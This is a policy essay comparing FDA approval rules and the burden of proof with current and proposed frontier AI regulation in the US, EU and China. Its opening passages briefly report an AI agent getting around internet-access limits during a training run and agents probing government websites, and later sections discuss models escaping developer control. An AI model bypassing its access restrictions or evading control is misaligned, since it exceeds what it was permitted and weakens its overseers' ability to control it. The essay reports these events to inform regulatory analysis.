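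The companies made those decisions themselves. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, a model learns from scored attempts at a task. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

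In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around limits on internet access during a training run (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

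These pauses were like clinical holds that the companies imposed on themselves, since they stopped work because of what had happened before release. But OpenAI chose the scope of its pauses and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, whereas a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can resume a trial that is on hold.

The incidents happened during tests and the later part of training, so a single approval granted before pretraining would have come too early to deal with them. A regulator would need the power to intervene throughout training and testing, as the FDA can during a clinical trial.

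### Objections to earlier approval

A developer can hide internal use much more easily than a public release. It could copy a model at the end of a supervised training run and let its own engineers use the copy. Salvador rates this as one of the "deep" problems, which need significant further work if approval regulation is to succeed. Large training runs are hard to conceal, so the regulator would know that the model existed. But officials would rely heavily on inspections and whistleblowers to find out how the company was using it. Volkswagen's rigging of diesel emissions tests, for example, came to light in 2015 after an employee defied instructions and told regulators.

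Drug trials have more outside witnesses, since they take place in hospitals and clinics and review boards follow them. Salvador argues that AI developers would usually comply anyway, because a developer caught cheating could face slower approvals and fall behind its rivals. But *Certified Safe* also observes that secret internal use would be most tempting when a company believes it is close to an immensely valuable system, and the threat of slower approvals later might do little to deter it then. A law would also have to distinguish testing from use, since staff can't test a model without running it.

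Another objection is the burden on research. Clinical trials can take a decade in total, whereas Salvador thinks no AI developer's lead lasts more than a year. *Certified Safe* answers that the computing threshold would exempt nearly all projects and that planning during training would save time, but it still counts delay among the deep problems.

Small companies might suffer most. In the Tech Policy Press interview, Dunlop replied that the cost of training already tends to concentrate the industry in a few firms, which makes it easier to justify scrutinizing them strictly. He also noted that the European Medicines Agency has an office to help smaller companies and may charge them lower fees. His answer is fair on expense but doesn't address delay. Researchers often decide what to try next based on the last training run, and having to file detailed plans in advance could discourage them from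 changing course.

The objection most specific to training is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it exists. Developers can use scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier models, to predict how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power. Predicting a particular ability, such as hacking, is harder. Salvador concedes that the available methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly and relies on testing at checkpoints to catch them.

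The FDA faces a milder version of this problem when it lets a company give a drug to people for the first time. It has animal results, which may mislead, and it accepts the uncertainty because the trial is small and the doctors can stop it. A training authorization could work the same way if it certified only that the developer had secured the model and could halt the run, since it could not certify that the finished model would be safe.

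Requiring approval before the first risky internal test avoids much of this difficulty, because the model already exists and officials can examine both it and the plan for containing it. Approval at this stage would also most closely resemble an investigational new drug application. *Certified Safe* suggests that a legislature might start with release and later add approval before training. The events of July 2026 are a reason to start with internal testing instead.

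## How FDA law places the burden of proof

A law that requires approval must also settle who loses when the evidence is insufficient. That party bears what lawyers call the burden of proof, which combines a duty to produce evidence with a duty to persuade the decision-maker. Anyone judging an approval regime can ask who has to produce the evidence, who has to persuade, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

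A law could make a company run every test and still let it sell the product unless officials proved it dangerous. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) describes how the 1938 Act set different requirements for different products. A company could put a new chemical into food or cosmetics without submitting anything, and if the government suspected a hazard, it had to start proceedings and prove it. Drugs already on the market could stay there unless the FDA proved them dangerous, while makers of new drugs had to submit safety reports before selling them. Coal-tar dyes faced the strictest rule, because the FDA had to find each dye safe and certify every batch.

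| Product | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade | Standard | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chemicals and older drugs under the 1938 Act | Government | Government | Proof of a hazard | The product stays on sale |
| New drugs under the 1938 Act | Company | Company | Adequate tests that show safety for the labelled use | Sales may begin after 60 days |
| New drugs since 1962 | Company | Company | The same for safety, plus substantial evidence that the drug works | Sales remain illegal |

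A House committee under James Delaney held hearings on food chemicals in the early 1950s and recommended testing them for safety before use. Congress passed a law on food additives in 1958. US oversight of AI still mostly resembles the food rule from before 1958. The AI Now Institute points out that investigations of AI systems often begin with press coverage, outside audits, whistleblowers or consumer reports, so people with few resources do much of the work of establishing harm.

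### When the FDA does nothing

Section 505 of the 1938 Act let the government extend the 60-day wait to at most 180 days after filing if it needed more time to investigate (copy posted by Farm-to-Consumer, 2018). To block a drug, the government had to notify the company, offer a hearing and issue an order of refusal before the application took effect.

Between 1938 and 1962, a company could bear the burden of proof and still bring a drug to market without persuading anyone at the FDA, because its application took effect unless the agency acted in time. Companies filed about 13,000 applications in those years, or more than ten a week.

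The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (the Kefauver-Harris Amendments) reversed this default rule. The FDA now has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to either approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing on whether it can be approved. The applicant then has 30 days to accept the hearing. If the FDA misses its deadline, the drug still doesn't become lawful. The company can ask a court to order the FDA to decide, but the FDA may then refuse approval.

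After the default changed in 1962, a slow review could keep a good drug from patients, whereas before it could let a dangerous one reach them. The change also gave companies a reason to answer the agency's questions promptly.

Congress kept a less strict default for first human trials, which may begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects. A trial puts fewer people at risk, and doctors monitor them. An AI law could likewise set a less strict default for contained internal tests than for public releases.

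### The grounds for refusing a drug

Section 505(d), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lists seven grounds for refusing an application. In plain words, the FDA must refuse if it finds that:

1. The company did not run adequate tests, by all methods reasonably applicable, to show whether the drug is safe for the use on the proposed label.
2. The results show that the drug is unsafe for that use, or do not show that it is safe.
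3. The company's manufacturing methods, facilities and controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
4. The FDA has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe for that use.
5. There is no substantial evidence that the drug will have the effect that the company claims.
6. The application leaves out required patent information.
7. The label is false or misleading.

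The wording of the grounds on safety and manufacturing has barely changed since 1938. Congress added the effectiveness and labelling grounds in 1962 and the patent ground later.

The FDA can refuse a drug on most of these grounds without showing that it has hurt anyone. Poor tests, inconclusive results and missing information are each enough. A company that skips an experiment may avoid an unwelcome result, but it also gives the agency a reason to refuse the application. The tests must be capable of showing "whether or not" the drug is safe, so a study that could only have produced favorable results would be a weak basis for approval.

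When reviewers judge whether they know enough about safety, they may consider what the company sends and any other information they have, such as a report in a foreign medical journal.

The FDA can refuse a drug on manufacturing grounds even if it performed well in every study. A trial shows what happened to patients who took the batches made for that trial. If the company can't make the drug consistently, a doctor can learn little from those results about the next bottle.

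The statute defines substantial evidence of effectiveness as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what the company claims. This standard is strict about the kind of evidence, but it doesn't require certainty or agreement among all experts.

The company can partly protect itself against changing requirements by asking the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of its main trials. Once testing begins, the agency can depart from that agreement only if the company consents or a senior reviewer identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug.

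The list also limits the FDA's discretion. The agency must refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the Supreme Court noted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The company's burden is heavy, but the company can meet it, because the agency must approve a drug if none of the grounds for refusal applies. Officials can't refuse a drug because they think it is overpriced or that there are already enough similar drugs.

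Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an application* (2012), the FDA sends the applicant a "complete response letter" before it formally refuses an application, explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands. If the applicant then asks for a hearing, the agency moves to a formal refusal. Many companies prefer to fix the problems and resubmit.

At a hearing, the government does have to present some proof. In *Ubiotica Corporation v. Food and Drug Administration*, officials presented proof of why the applicant had not met its burden, and the court upheld a refusal based on five deficiencies. Proving these gaps in the company's case was much easier than proving that the drug was harmful. Another appeals court, in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, put the burden of demonstrating safety and effectiveness on the sponsor.

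When an applicant goes to court, the judges must accept the FDA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. This is the same phrase as before, but here it has its ordinary meaning in administrative law, roughly enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach that finding. So even if the company persuades the judges that its drug probably works, it still has to show that the FDA had no reasonable basis for finding otherwise or made a legal mistake.

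### Kelsey and the thalidomide application

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, when the 1938 rules were still in force. People in many countries were already taking the drug, and the application looked like an easy first assignment for Frances Kelsey. She and the colleagues who checked the chemistry and pharmacology thought it was poor. Before the 60-day review period ended, she told Merrell that the application was incomplete. When the company sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and she again found the application inadequate.

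Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about the nerve damage and whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, since something that could damage an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus. In May she reminded the company that it had to prove the drug was safe and that the FDA did not have to prove it caused side effects. Merrell had no adequate studies of the drug's use in pregnancy.

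Kelsey could block thalidomide because the tests were inadequate and the agency had too little information to judge the drug's safety. She didn't need to know that it caused birth defects. The statute also let her use outside information such as the letter from Britain.

The default rule, however, favoured Merrell. If Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had missed a deadline, the company could have started selling thalidomide without ever answering her questions. The law allowed a postponement of at most 180 days, and she could hold the drug off for the roughly 14 months between the application and its withdrawal in West Germany in late November 1961 only because each incomplete application restarted the clock. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

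If the FDA had borne the burden of proof, as it did for older drugs, it would have had no case against thalidomide in November 1960, when the first 60 days ended, because it had no evidence that the drug was dangerous. The letter about nerve damage, which came a few months later, might have justified a warning on the label, but it would have been a weak basis for banning a sedative that doctors abroad regarded as unusually safe. The evidence on birth defects became strong enough only in late 1961, when American doctors would already have been able to prescribe thalidomide freely for about a year.

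Thalidomide makes the FDA's approach look good because the drug turned out to be dangerous. Kelsey would have held back a harmless sedative just as long if its maker had submitted equally bad data, and few people would remember the case. Still, the example shows that the burden of proof determines whether a product can be sold while nobody knows if it is dangerous, a period that lasted more than a year for thalidomide.

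### Three standards for medical devices

Device makers also have to produce the evidence and persuade the FDA, but what they must show depends on the route to market. For full premarket approval, the maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. Under FDA regulations, this means valid scientific evidence that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and that the device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. As with drugs, a maker's failure to show this is itself a reason for the FDA to refuse approval.

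The application is correspondingly large. According to Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it includes laboratory and animal tests on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical data that include complications, device failures, patient complaints and tables of results for each subject.

For 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show substantial equivalence to an older device. Where the technology differs, this includes showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. This comparison offers little assurance if the older device was never shown to be safe. Many devices on sale before 1976 had never gone through federal review, and later products could claim equivalence to them. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that this route focuses on equivalence rather than safety. It cited figures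 of about 20 hours for the FDA's average 510(k) review and 1,200 hours for a full review.

The law automatically puts a new device with no equivalent into Class III, so without the De Novo route even a fairly harmless one would need full premarket approval. A De Novo applicant must show that general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or together with special requirements for that type of device. If the FDA agrees, it moves the device to Class I or II, and competitors can then use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with it. The first company to make such a device therefore bears a heavier burden than those that follow.

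In a typical recent year, the FDA has cleared around 3,000 devices through 510(k), granted a few dozen De Novo requests, and issued a few dozen premarket approvals, not counting changes to devices it had already approved. Roughly one in a hundred devices authorized through these three routes therefore goes through premarket approval, the strictest of them. The share of all new devices is even smaller, because many simple products are exempt from review before sale. On all three routes, though, the maker may not sell the device until the FDA authorizes it.

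"FDA-style approval" of AI could therefore mean very different things. A rule based on 510(k) might let a developer release a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous than an approved predecessor. This would be quick, but small increases in risk could accumulate. If each model were 5% riskier than the last and the tests could not detect the difference, every model would pass, but the tenth successor would be about 63% riskier than the original. Developers also release new models for their new abilities, and equivalence is hardest to show for those.

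### Whether anyone can prove a product safe

A common objection to putting the burden of proof on companies is that nobody can prove a product safe. Taken literally, this is true. Even a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a particular injury can't rule out a rate just under one in 1,000. At that rate, if a million people later took the drug, nearly 1,000 of them would be injured.

The law requires adequate tests by methods that are reasonably applicable, so a company doesn't have to run an experiment that nobody knows how to do. Congress also expected methods to improve, and it allowed the FDA to reconsider an approved drug in light of tests that were unavailable when it was approved.

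A drug can count as "safe" and still carry risks. Lehnhard notes that before 1962, companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked, but the FDA still considered effectiveness when judging safety. Since 2012 the statute has required the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, though Congress specified that this did not change the criteria for approval.

Regulators can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks only for a stated use. A drug that kills one patient in 1,000 would be easy to approve if it treated a cancer and saved 100 of every 1,000 patients who would otherwise have died. The same death rate would be unacceptable in a drug for hay fever. The drug's toxicity is the same in both cases, so someone who knew everything about the molecule except its use could not say whether it was safe in the legal sense.

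The intended use also limits what the company has to test, as it did for the insulin app UpDoc. In section 505(d), the safety grounds for refusing a drug all refer to the conditions of use on the proposed label, and the effectiveness ground refers to the effect the company claims.

The answer to the objection is weaker for a general-purpose AI model with no stated use, because there is no particular group of users to study and no particular benefit to weigh against the risks. "Adequate tests" loses much of its meaning, because a regulator can always think of another use that the developer didn't test. The regulator could refuse every model on that ground, or accept whatever tests the developer happened to run.

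In his essay, Carpenter also draws on the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. He argues that AI may be worse because no one has yet thought of some of the possible harms. Ordinary statistics needs a defined set of outcomes whose probabilities can be added up, and by his account medicine took a century or more to reach that point with drugs.

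Limiting the review to a few very dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, would reduce the problem by giving the developer a definite claim to prove. A developer could fail to prove it, as Merrell failed to prove that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. But the regulator would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept, without a particular benefit to weigh it against.

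## Who must prove what in current AI rules and bills

None of the main frontier AI bills in Congress would make developers bear the full burden of proof that a drug company bears. Two would tie release to government testing. Others would let a developer release a model unless officials could show that it was about to cause a catastrophe. The European Union and China already have rules on releasing AI models, and those rules divide the burden differently.

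### Testing with no pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy and to give the department whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

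As with premarket approval, a developer that refused the tests could not lawfully sell its model. But the developer would only have to cooperate with the tests, not pass them. The department would attack the model with techniques at least as good as those it expected from real attackers, then give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model the next day, even if the tests showed that the model was very good at helping people build weapons.

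The government would therefore produce most of the evidence, and nobody would have to persuade anyone else. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define "participate." A slow test could hold up a release indefinitely if developers had to wait for the results, but it would delay nothing if they only had to hand over the model.

The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including certification and licensing requirements based on its findings. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is reasonable given the lack of agreed safety standards and is in line with the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal. In the meantime, though, the bill would give officials no power to stop a model's release, even if they learned that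 it was dangerous.

### A review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November 2026, would make release depend partly on test results. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to describe its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

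The NSA would have 30 days to check a model, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer wants the review to be compulsory because, as he argued in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, "good actors" would cooperate with the government but the country could not rely on everyone to do so. He also thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill would go well beyond the voluntary testing in the June 2026 executive order.

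Under this bill, the developer would supply the model and its own test results, but the NSA would have to find the problems. The FDA can refuse a drug because its tests are poor, but here poor tests would mainly leave the NSA with more work in the same 30 or 60 days. The bill's effect would also depend heavily on whether the NSA could recommend against releasing a model or only ask for changes such as stronger safeguards.

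The deadline closely resembles the one in the 1938 drug law, which also let sales begin if the FDA had not acted in time. The 1938 Act was in some ways more generous to the regulator, because it allowed a longer extension and an incomplete application restarted the review period. Under a fixed 60-day limit, Frances Kelsey would have run out of time to review thalidomide.

The NSA would face the same problem if its review period began before the submission was complete. A developer could submit its model on the first day and important training records on the fiftieth, leaving the agency ten days to study them even with the extension. The bill's sponsors could prevent this by starting the review period only when the submission is complete and pausing it while the agency waits for an answer.

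Letting a developer go ahead after the deadline stops an agency from blocking a model by never deciding, and it supports Gottheimer's claim that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation." There are few frontier developers, so the NSA would also be less likely to miss deadlines because of volume than the FDA was under the 1938 Act. But a missed deadline could do more lasting damage with AI than with drugs if the developer then published the weights. A more cautious version of the bill could let closed models go ahead after a missed deadline but require developers to keep weights private until the NSA had finished its review.

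### Making the government prove the danger

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, but they would have to publish a report about it before or at the time of release. The report would cover matters such as the model's intended use and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other cosponsors.

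The bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without registering. But registration requires only a fee and a statement of who owns the company and how to contact it. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is licensing rather than approval regulation.

The government's power comes from emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

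An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
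4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Renewing it for up to another 90 days requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, but the burden is lighter than it sounds. The department would have to persuade a hearing officer chosen by its own Secretary. The developer could then sue, but a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during the case.

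The emergency orders would also expire, unlike the FDA's clinical holds. An AI developer could wait for an order to lapse, which it would do unless the Secretary could justify it again. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on very large risks. For example, a developer would have 72 hours to report a model that escaped its control, even if the model had harmed nobody. The Secretary could stop work on that model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have required a report, but the Secretary might have struggled to show that a catastrophe on the scale the bill requires was imminent.

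A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would make an emergency order easier to carry out but wouldn't change who has to justify one.

Anthropic's draft bill would require more of the government. The company had shared the draft privately with members of Congress, and Politico obtained a copy in the autumn of 2026. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people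 or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, neither the Commerce Department nor any other federal agency could shut down a model by itself, even if it was sure the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The model would stay in use while a judge considered the case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would normally stay suspended. The two texts define a catastrophe similarly, but this difference could matter more than the definitions if a dangerous model were already spreading.

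Developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish summaries of the results, as Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also recommends. Outside evaluators would review the developers and have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department's case would therefore rest heavily on evidence from the company it wanted to stop and from evaluators that company could pay. If the tests were inconclusive, the department would probably lose, whereas the FDA would reject a drug application with inconclusive tests.

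One reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a court would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that in June 2026 the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. But Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, which is much milder than what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. Axios describes his proposal as an agency modelled on the FAA that could block unsafe models. The FAA requires a manufacturer to prove that its aircraft is safe, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove that a model was unsafe.

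Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill, which might let the government block a release without going to a judge first. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). When Reuters described the terms in September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

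Under this draft, the developer would have to start the court case, so delay would hurt the developer. But the reported terms don't specify who would have to prove what. The law would be close to premarket approval if the government could block any model that the developer had not shown to be safe, and closer to the FRONTIER Act if officials had to show a specific danger before calling a model "unsafe". Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models, which would at least give officials evidence of their own.

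### Proposals for a required pass

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. The AI industry would pay for it, as US brokerage firms pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them under a government regulator. Most of the new body's board would be independent. The plan would cover models from any country, whether or not the developer published the weights.

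Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Axios gives the timing as up to 30 days before release, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives it as 30 days or more. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust," developers would have to pass them before offering a frontier model in the United States.

Only the second stage would be approval regulation, and its strictness would depend on what the body required for a pass. If the body passed any model in which its testers found no serious danger, the testers would effectively bear the burden of proof, and a model with well-hidden dangerous abilities would pass. The body could instead require the developer to show that it had looked properly for such abilities and had adequate safeguards against them. That would be closer to the FDA's method, since poor evidence would count against the developer.

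Hassabis has not set a date for the second stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Kahn also reports criticism of FINRA, which labelled no high-risk brokerages as restricted in its first year with the power to do so, though a consulting firm found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A testing body that depended on AI companies for money might be similarly reluctant to fail their models.

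Geoffrey Hinton has proposed something much closer to drug approval. In an interview that the British press published on 3 November 2026, he called for an international authority modelled on drug regulation, Libnanews reports. Before marketing a model, a company would have to give the authority evidence for comparing the expected benefits with the possible harms. If the authority worked like the FDA, the company would also have to persuade it that the benefits were greater.

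Hinton's proposal is the clearest attempt to give AI developers the burden of proof that drug companies bear, but comparing benefits and harms would be very difficult for a general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Its evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Unlike Hinton's proposal, the bill doesn't make release depend on that judgment.

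If a model had a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected loss would be 100 lives. Its developer might claim that it would save more than 100 lives by speeding up medical research, and nobody could check this before release. A developer could use a claim that large to justify almost any risk. Drug regulators avoid much of this problem by judging each drug for a stated use.

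Patients who take a drug tend to receive its benefits and bear most of its risks, and they can refuse it. People killed in an AI-assisted attack might never have used the model or agreed to the risk. A regulator could therefore set a risk limit that no benefit could justify exceeding, and weigh benefits against harms only for models below it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development and release of "superintelligence," WLRN reports. Their summary defines the term partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A permanent ban would give developers no way to win approval by proving a system safe, so in this respect it would be stricter than drug law.

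### Rules in force in the European Union and China

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union without prior approval. The EU AI Act instead imposes duties on the company, which are heaviest for models the law treats as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them fail. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay, according to Libnanews.

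The provider produces the evidence under this system and has to show that it is meeting its duties. One way to do so is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. But the provider doesn't have to persuade anyone before release, and a model can lawfully stay on the market until the European Commission requires the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Poor testing may break the law, but it doesn't keep a model off the market as it would a drug.

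China requires more before launch. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the authorities. Under Chinese technical standards, providers must test the service on sets of questions and meet minimum pass rates. They must also show that it refuses prohibited requests without refusing too many acceptable ones.

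In practice, a provider waits for the authorities to accept its filing before it launches, so the Chinese system links testing to a decision much as the FDA does. But the subject of the tests is very different. They deal largely with what the service says, including political content that the state prohibits, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. A model could do well on them and still be able to help someone attack a computer network. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company can use a model internally without going through this process.

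China's system shows that a government can require AI companies to submit test results before launch and still have a large AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that such a system can prevent catastrophes, because checking a chatbot's answers to set questions is easier than finding out what an AI agent could do with software tools and several days to work.

### Congress after the November elections

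When the new Congress meets in January 2027, bills that haven't passed will have expired, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. These majorities let them choose which bills the committees consider, but not pass a mandatory approval law by themselves. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In September, President Trump dismissed AI company heads' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax."

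Democrats also haven't agreed on who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

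Politico reported in November that Trahan was strengthening the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. It would also override state laws only where they were less strict. None of these reported changes would require approval before release, so the American AI Security Act remains the House bill that comes closest to doing so.

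### Comparing an inconclusive test

These texts differ most clearly when the evidence is poor. Suppose a developer's tests leave it uncertain whether a new model could give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the authority in Hinton's proposal followed the FDA's approach, the developer would have failed to make its case and could not release the model. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would run its own tests and could ask for stronger safeguards, but the developer could release the model if the agency ran out of time.

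Under Anthropic's draft or the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model, and the government would have a weak case for stopping it because the results are uncertain. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also allow the release if the developer had cooperated with the Energy Department. In the EU, the provider would have to keep assessing and reducing the risk but would not need to wait for an official decision.

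Hinton's proposal is therefore the most like the FDA in substance. The second stage of Hassabis's plan and the American AI Security Act both link testing to a decision about release, though the bill has a default that Congress abandoned for drugs in 1962. China's system also does this, but mostly for different harms. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill resembles the FDA only superficially, because it bans untested models but gives officials no power to reject a model they have tested. The EU AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are not presented as approval systems. Whether the Senate negotiators' draft would work like FDA approval depends on how they define an unsafe model.

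| Text or proposal | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade | Standard | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department, using the developer's materials | Nobody | None for release | Release is probably lawful if the developer has cooperated |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | NSA, with information from the developer | NSA identifies changes, which the developer must generally make | Whether the model enables serious cyber threats or helps with certain weapons | Release is lawful after the 30-day review, or 60 days with an extension |
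| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developer and outside evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Release is lawful, and existing orders lapse |
| Anthropic's draft (autumn 2026) | Developer and outside evaluators | Commerce Department, before a federal judge | Foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed catastrophe | Release is lawful |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Not settled | Not settled, though the company would have to start a court challenge | "Unsafe," not yet defined | Not settled |
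| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Standards body | Nobody | None that binds the developer | Release is lawful |
| Hassabis, required stage | Standards body | Depends on what counts as a pass | Tests still to come | Release would presumably have to wait |
| Hinton | Company | Company | Expected benefits against possible harms | Release would presumably have to wait |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Provider on its duties, but nobody before release | Up-to-date evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | Release is lawful |
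| China's filing rules | Provider | Provider | Minimum pass rates on sets of test questions | In practice, the service waits |

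## Specifying the evidence that counts as proof

A law that requires developers to prove their models safe must also define what counts as proof. For drugs, Congress settled part of this by requiring adequate and well-controlled investigations, and the FDA has spent six decades working out the details. AI has no such tradition. *Certified Safe* lists five major challenges for approval regulation, two of which concern evidence: writing a specific and complete list of requirements, and devising experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

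### What makes a drug trial convincing

Suppose a company gives a new cough medicine to 200 people, and 140 of them feel better within a week. This proves almost nothing, because most coughs clear up anyway. To find out how many of those people would have recovered without the medicine, the company needs a control group that takes a placebo or the usual treatment.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike. Doctors who choose which patients get the drug may favour the sickest, or the ones they expect to do well. Random assignment prevents this and, on average, balances the groups for age, weight and even traits nobody thought to measure. Statisticians can then calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. Where possible, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes can't influence the results.

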